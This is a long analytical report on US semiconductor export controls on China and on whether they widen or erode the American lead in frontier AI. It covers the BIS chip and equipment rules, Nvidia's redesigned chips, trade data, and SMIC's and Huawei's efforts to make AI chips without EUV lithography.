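# Do US semiconductor export controls widen or erode the American lead in frontier AI?

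## The question and the technology behind it

US semiconductor export controls limit which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. The current controls date from October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. It later added high-bandwidth memory, which leading AI chips need. The controls target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build the best of these models, Chinese companies are their closest competitors, and both governments treat the lead as a matter of national power.

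The best-known opponents in the dispute want much the same outcome but disagree about what the controls cause. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip designer Nvidia, argues against tighter controls. Yet he told the Senate Banking Committee in his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, also wants America ahead, but would sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

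### The case for denial and the case against it

Supporters of the controls argue that having more chips leads to better AI models. A model's capability rises fairly predictably with compute, the processing power available for training and running it. Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) illustrates this with made-up numbers: a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. A technique that doubles efficiency would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. But companies then spend the saving on a stronger model, and Amodei expected American and Chinese labs to pick up the same techniques, which would leave the side with more chips ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that labs discover such techniques by running experiments, which also take compute.

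China has skilled engineers, plenty of data and cheap energy, but the policy group American Action Forum describes compute as one of the few inputs to AI that is both scarce and subject to supply-chain controls. If that is right, denying China chips restricts the input where China is weakest and Washington has the most influence. The American lead might then compound, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Amodei raised this only as a possibility, and thought it unclear whether a period of sole American leadership would last.

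The opposing argument is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers improve by giving them customers. Revenue pays for a chip company's next design, higher volume helps its factories learn to produce fewer faulty parts, and users write the software that makes its chips worth buying. Chinese AI firms had little reason to put up with a weaker domestic product while they could buy from Nvidia, but the controls took that option away. In prepared remarks for a House interview on 1 December 2026, reported by EconoTimes, Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned that restrictions could leave the Chinese technology company Huawei with a protected home market in which to build up scale and standards. The year before, Fortune (2025) quoted him as crediting the controls with giving Chinese firms "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to move faster.

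*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an all-out, state-backed Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in response to the controls. Its three authors argue that the drive can succeed if Chinese chips are nearly as good as the best American ones, because they would then win customers whose money funds the next round of development. Meanwhile, American firms lose sales that would have funded their own research. The authors accept that keeping the most advanced technology from China makes sense for national security and that the controls set China back for a while, but they call the controls a short-term palliative.

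Both chief executives have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. But each argument has backers outside those companies. In a Hudson Institute text, David Feith also treats compute as the likely decisive factor. On the other side, Milton Mueller contends in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026) that Washington is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese firms towards local suppliers. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but objects to closing off the whole Chinese market.

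The critics' argument is weak on causation, because it requires the controls to produce an effort that China would not have made anyway. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main industrial plan and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. Mueller himself notes that the Chinese government now discourages its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. This could mean that Beijing wants self-sufficiency whatever Washington does, or that Washington is helping Beijing achieve it.

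### What it would mean to erode the lead

The claim that the controls erode the American lead can mean that the gap is shrinking from year to year, that it is smaller than it would have been without the controls, or that it shrinks before the date when a lead matters most. A person can believe any one of these without believing the others, but in much of the public argument, people offer evidence for one as proof of another.

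An example with invented numbers shows how much they differ. Suppose America starts with ten times as much compute as China, and that multiple then changes as follows.

| American compute as a multiple of China's | Start | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 10 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Without controls | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

By year 6 the American lead has fallen from 10 to 5 under the controls, but without them it would have been 3. The controls have therefore made the lead larger than it would have been, even though it has shrunk. Someone who looks only at the upper row will miss this and conclude that the policy is failing.

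The numbers for year 9 match the critics' account. Without controls, Chinese firms buy American chips at once, so the gap shrinks quickly and then levels off while they keep depending on American suppliers. With controls, the gap shrinks slowly until Chinese factories catch up, and by year 9 it is 2, compared with 3 without controls. Supporters are right about year 6 and critics are right about year 9, though both agree on all the numbers in the table.

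Nobody can observe the lower row, and its contents depend on what Washington would have permitted. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers a scenario in which China could buy the best chipmaking machines from 2019 onwards. China's leading chip manufacturer would then probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, and free trade would have built up Chinese industry. Huang's argument is about selling finished chips, which could keep Chinese buyers dependent. A government can allow chip sales while withholding the machines, so evidence that the machine controls work does not settle whether the chip controls do.

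Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, traces much of the current dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If recursive self-improvement soon gives the front-runner a decisive advantage, the early columns are nearly all that matter. If its effects arrive gradually, the later columns matter too.

### What is inside an AI chip

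"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the two core components of a packaged AI chip are the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores the data and feeds it to the logic die.

The speed of a logic die depends on how many arithmetic units it contains, how fast they run, and whether data reaches them in time. The number of units depends on the process node (the generation of chipmaking technology, such as 7 nm), because newer nodes fit more transistors into the same area. A manufacturer limited to an older node can compensate with a larger die, but a single die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres.

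HBM consists of ordinary memory dies stacked to fit far more capacity into a small area. The stacks sit right beside the logic die, and thousands of tiny wires join the two. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry wiring that dense, so manufacturers mount both on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with fine copper lines. The short distance and the large number of parallel wires make the memory fast. With slower memory, the arithmetic units would sit idle waiting for data, however many there were.

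Packaging is the finishing step that assembles logic dies and memory into one device. It has also become a way to add performance, because a larger package can hold several logic dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One bad joint can waste every expensive part in the package, so packaging skill matters more as packages grow.

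### Who makes the parts

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. American AI chips depend on a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and China is trying to reproduce most of that supply chain at home.

| Stage | Main suppliers to the American side | Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | Huawei, with its Ascend series |
| Making logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
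| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | CXMT |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | None in production |

American chip designers include Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In China, Huawei is the leading chip designer, SMIC is the leading contract manufacturer, and CXMT is the largest memory maker.

Lithography, the last row, is the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest features, while deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older generation, print coarser ones. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, which cost more than $100 million each, according to AI Frontiers. No Chinese company has received one, because the Dutch government blocked the first sale under American pressure. Chinese chipmakers do have DUV machines, which the controls only partly cover.

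This geography gives Washington its leverage, but the controls work only as long as the Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and South Korean governments cooperate. The controls also work better on chipmaking machines than on chips. According to the CSIS paper, the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain, whereas chips are small, easy to hide and produced by the million.

The two supply chains have also overlapped. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms. So growth in the number of Huawei chips does not by itself show indigenization, the replacement of foreign chips, memory and tools with Chinese-made ones.

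### Why both training and use take many chips

Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time as a computer processes enormous amounts of text and other data. One chip would take far too long, so developers split the work. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips. These chips have to exchange results constantly, and they spend more time waiting for one another as their number grows. Fast connections and good software therefore determine how much of the chips' rated performance a developer gets.

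Amodei notes that AI companies own many more chips than they use to train their headline models. They use the rest to develop the ideas behind a model and to work on larger models that are not yet ready or need a second attempt.

Running a finished model (inference) places different demands on a chip than training does. The chip first processes the user's whole request at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then produces the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's weights for each piece, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. A processor with slow memory can therefore be adequate for the first stage but too slow for the second. The number of chips needed also rises with the number of users and the length of the answers.

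A company can therefore have enough chips to build a strong model but too few to offer it widely. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access to its service, and AI Frontiers presumes that it lacked the capacity to meet demand. Critics of the controls also often cite DeepSeek. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) attributes the company's competitive models to better memory management and synthetic data rather than the most advanced chips, though it concedes that the controls limit Chinese computing resources. The two accounts are compatible because Chatham House's concerns how the models were built, while AI Frontiers' concerns the capacity to serve them to users.

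### Three ways to measure the lead

According to AI Frontiers in July 2025, the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. Their effect on the American lead therefore depends on how the lead is measured, and three measures matter here.

The production gap is the ratio of the compute in new chips made for each side in one year. Analysts measure this compute in H100-equivalents (H100e) instead of counting chips, because one chip may do many times the work of another. One H100e is the rated performance of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The unit leaves out memory and software, and Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's.

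The installed compute gap is the ratio of the compute each side can use at a given date, counting all chips in service, including those from earlier years. The Chinese total includes American chips that Chinese firms have bought or smuggled in, and those they use by remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre in another country. Suppose that American designers supply 100 units of compute in a year and Chinese designers supply 5. The production gap is 20. If Chinese firms get the use of 15 of the American units, the American side has 85 left and the Chinese side has 20, so the ratio for that year's additions is only about 4. Tighter enforcement would raise this second ratio without changing how many chips are made.

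The model gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones on a stated measure. A ratio of compute does not convert directly into months, partly because returns to compute diminish. In Amodei's illustration, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same 20 points. The cost of reaching any given level of ability also keeps falling, so a lab with fewer chips can later reach a level the leaders have already passed. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can shorten the wait. The lag also has causes other than chips. The think tank Brookings attributes the constraints on Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to a shortage of capital as well as to the export controls.

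## What the rules restrict and how chips are measured against them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. It specifies which goods, destinations, buyers and uses require a licence and announces how it will judge applications, but it seldom forbids a sale outright. In October 2022 it adopted a "presumption of denial" for applications to export advanced AI chips to China, which comes close to a ban. It revised the controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, largely to close gaps that Chinese companies and their suppliers had found.

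### The October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on military and human-rights grounds. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to improve the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to track its own citizens. The rule's stated aims did not include an American lead in commercial AI. The CSIS paper, drawing on the think tank's analyst Greg Allen, describes broader goals: to weaken Chinese AI by cutting off high-end chips, to stop China making such chips itself, and to stop it building its own chipmaking machines by withholding Western components. Any verdict on the policy depends on which of these goals it is judged against, because a rule could deprive a weapons laboratory of a supercomputer even if it failed to keep Chinese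 chatbots behind.

BIS required a licence for chips above a performance threshold and for computers containing them. It also required a licence for many weaker chips if the exporter knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion double-precision calculations a second within about 1,180 cubic metres.

For chipmaking, BIS listed certain machines and then went further by restricting supplies to whole factories. An exporter needs a licence to send anything that falls under American export law, even an ordinary spare part, to a Chinese factory that it knows makes any of these:

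- logic chips at the 16/14 nm node or newer, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat;
- DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM, with a half-pitch (half the spacing between repeated features) of 18 nm or less;
- NAND flash storage with 128 or more layers.

BIS said it would review licence applications case by case for factories owned by American or allied companies. It also required licences to supply Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines, because China would no longer need to import these machines if it could make its own.

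The rule covers people as well as goods. "US persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, need a licence to ship equipment to an advanced Chinese factory, help someone else ship it, or service it there. They need one even for foreign machines that are not otherwise subject to American law. Earlier law restricted such help mainly when the person knew of a military use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made it nearly impossible to know whether a use was military, so it required a licence whatever the final use.

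### How BIS measures a chip

The measure of performance is a multiplication. BIS takes the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiplies it by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts different chips on one scale. A rate of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and a rate of 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800, the threshold that BIS set in 2022. The chip rule of October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), kept that threshold and renamed the measure total processing performance (TPP):

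TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillions of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer advertises, excluding the higher figures some makers quote for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros.

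In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it met the arithmetic threshold and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Training depends on fast links, but Nvidia could avoid the licence requirement by slowing a chip's links without reducing its arithmetic speed. For China, it built the H800, which has the same arithmetic speed for AI work as the H100 but links of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. It made the same change to the older A100, whose links ran at 600, to produce the A800. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully buy a chip with more than three times the threshold level of arithmetic.

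A year later BIS concluded that chips just outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. It dropped the link-speed test, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to trigger the licence requirement. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. The thresholds for chips designed or marketed for data centres became:

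| What the exporter needs for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| A licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS, which may then demand a licence | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS, which may then demand a licence | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The density test stops a buyer from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the main threshold. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be the H100's, far above 5.92, and it would still need a licence. A designer can get below the density limit only by spreading a small amount of computing power over a lot of silicon, which is expensive. Adding cheap, older silicon to the package does not help, because BIS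 counts only dies made with non-planar transistors.

Applying both rules to Nvidia's published specifications gives these approximate results:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second at 16 bits | 990 | 990 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,800 | 15,800 | 2,370 |
| Links to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Logic die area, square millimetres | 814 | 814 | 814 |
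| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 chip test | Yes | No | No |
| Licence needed for China under the 2023 chip test | Yes | Yes | No |

The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so once BIS removed the link-speed test they needed a licence whatever their density. American officials instead said that the density threshold would capture the two chips, according to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication.

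The H20 was Nvidia's response to the 2023 rule. Nvidia kept a full-size die but cut its arithmetic speed by about 85%. This put the chip's TPP just under 2,400 and its density below 3.2, so Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. Link speed no longer counted, so Nvidia restored it to 900 GB/s. Memory speed had never counted, and the H20's memory is faster than the original H100's. The H20 is much weaker for training, but it is far better than its TPP suggests at producing answers from a finished model, where memory speed is often the limit. BIS did not require a licence for its sale until April 2025.

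These redesigns show that the effect of the rules depends heavily on the measure they use. Under the 2022 test, Chinese buyers lost some link speed and almost no arithmetic performance. Under the 2023 test, they lost most of the arithmetic performance in each Nvidia chip they could still buy without a licence, but the chip was still good for serving users.

BIS also had evidence in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. It responded by requiring a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. It also extended the chip controls to more than 40 additional countries from which chips might be resold to China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS updated public information page on export controls imposed on advanced computing* (2022), a summary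 that the agency later updated. BIS's only step on the rental of chips abroad was to ask cloud companies for comments.

### How American law reaches foreign factories

TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced dies in Taiwan, and a finished chip can reach its buyer without entering the United States. BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule to control such sales. Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024) explains that a foreign-made item can fall under American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant, is a product of such technology.

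Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer uses American design software and machines to make an AI chip for a Chinese customer. If the chip exceeds the performance threshold and the manufacturer knows it is going to China, the manufacturer needs a US licence, even though no American company is party to the sale. BIS said in a later rule that exceeding the threshold without American technology, software and tools is extremely challenging, so in practice the requirement covers nearly every manufacturer that could make such a chip.

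In the October 2022 rule, BIS applied the principle to advanced chips bound for China, items for Chinese supercomputers, and a wider range of goods for 28 organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations whose suppliers need a licence. The 28 include supercomputing centres and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii. BIS also required some Chinese companies to have a licence to send their own chip designs abroad for manufacture if they had used American software to create them.

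The rule has wide legal reach, but BIS has no inspectors in foreign factories, and most versions of the rule depend on what the seller knows. A customer can evade it by buying through a shell company until someone notices.

### Why Washington needs the Dutch and the Japanese

American law alone is less effective at restricting chipmaking machines. American companies make many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers on a chip, but ASML in the Netherlands leads in lithography, and Japanese firms compete across several steps. If American companies alone stopped selling, Chinese factories could buy some of what they needed from Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The limits on US persons removed American engineers from advanced Chinese factories, but not Dutch or Japanese ones.

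Washington therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed to introduce their own controls on certain machines during 2023 (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, *Throwing sand in the chips*, 2026). The Japanese controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, so Chinese factories had most of a year after the American rule to buy these machines. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security widened its own list with a separate rule on machines, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

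In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. The rule can now cover a machine built abroad if it contains a chip made with American technology, and almost every modern machine contains chips. But BIS exempted a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands and left them to apply their own controls. So for the older DUV lithography machines that China's advanced factories depend on, Dutch and Japanese licensing decisions matter at least as much as the American rule.

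### December 2024: memory and the machine builders

By late 2024, China had responded to the controls by funding its own toolmakers, building more factories and supporting semiconductor research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited these efforts as the reason for its next rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule's stated aim was to impede China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry, which BIS tied to China's goal of a world-class military by 2049. In 2022 BIS had written mostly about what China would do with advanced chips, but it now treated Chinese self-sufficiency as a threat in itself.

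The largest addition was high-bandwidth memory. Chinese designers already could not buy restricted Nvidia chips, but they could still import this memory to use with their own logic dies. BIS restricted it, reasoning that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. BIS also clarified that its controls cover software keys, the codes that unlock or renew licensed programs, including chip-design software.

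The package contained eight new categories of controlled goods and eight revised ones, covering memory, machines and the related software and know-how, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). On the same day, BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) notes that nine of these, and seven organisations already listed, also came under special limits on foreign-made items. Naming companies spares exporters from guessing which Chinese factories make advanced chips, a problem they had complained about since 2022.

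### January 2025: the factories and the wider world

A contract chip factory makes dies to other companies' designs and may not know what a design can do. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told such factories to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS admitted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that this was inadequate. Some chips with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance threshold. A customer can also order a die just under the limit and pay another company to package it into something more powerful. Contracts may forbid the factory from examining the design file, which does not always reveal the chip's performance anyway.

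BIS wrote that the danger was "not hypothetical". According to CSIS, Huawei reportedly used shell companies to have TSMC make about two million dies for its Ascend AI processors.

The new rule shifted the burden of proof by requiring a factory or packaging company to get a licence before sending certain advanced logic dies anywhere in the world, unless the transaction meets one of three sets of conditions. BIS chose to rely more on facts that these companies can check than on a customer's own description of a chip. The factory knows which process node it used, and it can confirm the number of transistors with the packaging company.

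In the same month BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions for sales that posed little risk of diversion or served American interests. The aim was to stop restricted chips from reaching China through third countries. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. Chip sales to many countries that the 2023 rule had not covered therefore still needed no licence.

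### Chips now, machines later

Chip controls affect the gap in installed compute within months, but only by limiting new purchases. A Chinese company that cannot buy 10,000 H100s this year will have to run its data centres without them, but it keeps the chips it already has. In 2022 BIS even allowed sellers to keep repairing lawfully exported chips and updating their software, except in supercomputers.

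Controls on chipmaking machines act more slowly. A factory that bought 20 lithography machines before a ban can still run all 20 afterward, and its output may not suffer for a long time. The ban limits the factory when it needs to add production lines, move to a newer node or replace a worn part. The effect appears in the production gap and grows as factories elsewhere receive better machines.

Chip controls protect Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition at home, as critics warn, while controls on chipmaking machines limit how well Chinese factories can supply that market. If both work, Chinese firms lose foreign chips and cannot make enough of their own. If Chinese factories get the machines anyway, the critics' prediction that the controls will erode the American lead becomes much more plausible, because Huawei then has a growing supply of chips and customers who cannot buy foreign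 ones.

Stockpiling is one reason it is hard to date when a control on chipmaking machines begins to matter. In 2023 BIS defended putting the 2022 rule into force almost immediately, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key machines and hoard parts. Yet in December 2024 it gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with new limits on memory, foreign-made items and many machines. That left about four weeks for final shipments, and Chinese companies had already been stockpiling memory in expectation of the rule.

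The rules also bar American staff from servicing machines in an advanced Chinese factory without a licence. Chipmaking machines need skilled servicing and a steady supply of parts, which gives the supplier's government some power over machines sold years earlier. Without American servicing, how long the machines keep working depends on the factory's store of parts, its own engineers and any help other governments still permit.

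Many machines can make both ordinary and advanced chips. A factory may buy one for 28 nm production, which the factory controls do not restrict, and later use it for finer production. BIS anticipated some of this by requiring a licence for certain equipment when the exporter does not know what the factory makes, but it cannot easily monitor how a machine is used after delivery.

### What happened to trade

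Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked for these effects in customs data. They followed monthly exports from the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea in 32 product categories between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared trade in goods that American controls affected with similar unaffected trade, before and after four rounds of restrictions between June 2020 and November 2023.

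American chip exports to China fell by 21%, about as much as they would have under an export tax of 4 to 7%. Bonnet and colleagues found no statistically significant change in American exports of chipmaking machines. Other countries' exports of these machines to China rose by 66% on average, roughly $11.5 billion above the yearly average before the controls. The increase was 139% for the European Union and 65% for Japan. It appeared after about eight months and lasted. Only Taiwan sold less of both chips and machines, which the researchers attribute to its close ties with the American industry.

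The 21% figure is a poor guide to how much AI compute China lost. The customs categories are broad and mix advanced processors with ordinary chips that BIS did not restrict, and they record dollar value, not performance. Many Nvidia chips also ship from Asia and never appear as American exports. A severe cut in AI chips could easily show up as a mild decline in the total.

The finding on machines is more informative, though its cause is uncertain. The paper interprets it as a sign that China changed its purchasing in response to actual or expected restrictions. That fits the months between the American rule and the Dutch and Japanese ones, when Chinese factories had a strong reason to buy early. But China was also expanding its production of older chips, which requires machines too, under plans that predate the controls. The customs data do not show which machines went to advanced factories.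 Whatever the cause, Chinese chipmakers acquired far more foreign equipment in the years when Washington was trying to limit it, and much of that equipment can stay in production long after the rules took effect.

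## Making AI chips without the best lithography: SMIC and Huawei's Ascend

Chinese chipmakers have bought a lot of foreign equipment, but they have never received an EUV lithography machine. SMIC therefore makes its most advanced chips with older DUV machines, and it has made more advanced chips with them than Washington intended. The US restricted SMIC in 2020 to stop it from making chips more advanced than 10 nm, according to the 2023 CSIS paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. In August 2023, Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

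Huawei's Ascend AI chips now depend on the same manufacturer, whose process limits how powerful each chip can be.

### Printing fine lines with coarse light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and an aperture of 1.35. With k₁ at 0.28, the half-pitch is 40 nm, so the lines repeat every 80 nm. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, so they can print lines that repeat every 33 nm, even with a smaller aperture of 0.33 and a less demanding k₁ of 0.4.

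The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm (node names no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip). An EUV machine can print wiring this fine in one exposure, but a DUV machine cannot, so SMIC has to use multiple patterning, which builds up one layer of the chip in several passes.

The simplest method is to expose the layer twice, so that the second set of lines falls between the lines of the first. Another method, which needs fewer exposures, is to print one set of lines, coat their sides with a thin film and then remove the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this again turns two walls into four, so a pattern that repeated every 80 nm now repeats every 20 nm. Huawei has filed patents on this four-wall version, called quadruple patterning, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

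These methods require more machines and more time per wafer, and they yield fewer good dies. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine three times, so the machine finishes only a third as many of those layers. Each pass must line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and an error in any pass can spoil the wafer. The film-and-wall method needs fewer exposures but adds rounds of deposition and etching, and the factory still has to use further exposures to cut the lines to length.

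TSMC was also mass-producing 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, and adopted EUV later because it makes production faster and more reliable. SMIC followed with a 7 nm process called N+1, which it first used for cryptocurrency-mining chips, which are simple and have little dense memory. SMIC made the Mate 60 Pro's processor on the next version, N+2. Its best process in mass production is now N+3.

Multiple patterning relies so heavily on etching and deposition that lithography machines are not necessarily the scarcest equipment. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (early 2025) cites anonymous industry sources who thought SMIC had enough Dutch DUV machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month. But SMIC was processing only about 20,000 a month at 7 nm because it was short of American etching, deposition and inspection machines. Two other Chinese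 chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such machines after telling American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. According to the same sources, SMIC had received these machines and others from a Huawei factory by early 2025, and was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. The American controls on use had therefore delayed the machines' use in 7 nm production but not prevented it.

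Using multiple patterning, SMIC has reached about half the transistor density of TSMC's best process, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to hold through 2030.

| | SMIC's leading process | Million transistors per mm² | TSMC's leading process | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N+3 | 113 | N3P | 224 |
| 2028 | N+4 | 137 | A16 | Over 250 |
| Around 2030 | N+5 | No published figure | A14 | About twice SMIC's |

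SMIC could reach more advanced processes with DUV, but each step would need more passes, reduce throughput, and raise costs and risk. Epoch AI does not expect it to get beyond a 5 nm-class process this decade. SMIC also trails foreign rivals significantly in energy efficiency, even though it packed transistors more tightly on N+3, according to a teardown of a Huawei phone chip reported in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026).

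### Why Huawei shrank its dies

A larger die can make up for an older node, but it is also more likely to contain a flaw. If fatal defects fall at random across the wafer, the yield is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

A is the die's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit area. Epoch AI takes a 137 mm² phone processor, the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. The natural logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, so D is 0.357 divided by 137, or about 0.0026 per square millimetre. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would have about two fatal defects on average, and only about 12% of such dies would have none.

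Applying the same defect density to Huawei's AI chips, with a standard estimate of how many dies fit on a 300 mm wafer, gives these figures:

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Close to the maximum size | 800 | 12% | 65 | 8 |

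The 910C and the newer 950 each contain two logic dies, so a wafer would provide enough working dies for about 7 of the 910C or 25 of the 950. On paper, the 910C has about 0.8 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, and the 950 has 0.5 times. By accepting a slower chip, Huawei would more than double the computing power it gets from each wafer, from the equivalent of fewer than 6 H100s to nearly 13.

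Reports of SMIC's yield on the 665 mm² die conflict. CSIS's sources put it at about 20% in early 2025, close to the 18% in the table, while the Financial Times reported 40%. By the same formula, a 40% yield would imply about 83% on the 137 mm² phone die, but CSIS's sources gave 50 to 70% for SMIC's phone chips, so the lower figure fits better. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked at reduced performance. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, CSIS estimates that about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects. Those dies were larger, at 826 mm², which implies that TSMC's defect density was less than half of SMIC's.

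These estimates are rough because real defects cluster, which spares some large dies, and because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process whose defect density is not public. CSIS expected yields to improve as SMIC gained equipment and experience. Better yields would help large dies most, so a return to large dies in a future Ascend chip would suggest that SMIC's process had matured.

### The Taiwanese dies inside the Ascend 910C

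Huawei introduced the first Ascend 910 in 2019, and American restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The next chip, the 910B, has one 665 mm² logic die, and the 910C puts two of those dies in one package. Many of the dies still came from TSMC, through the shell companies that led BIS to tighten its rules for contract factories. Epoch AI identifies the intermediary as Sophgo and estimates that it bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers.

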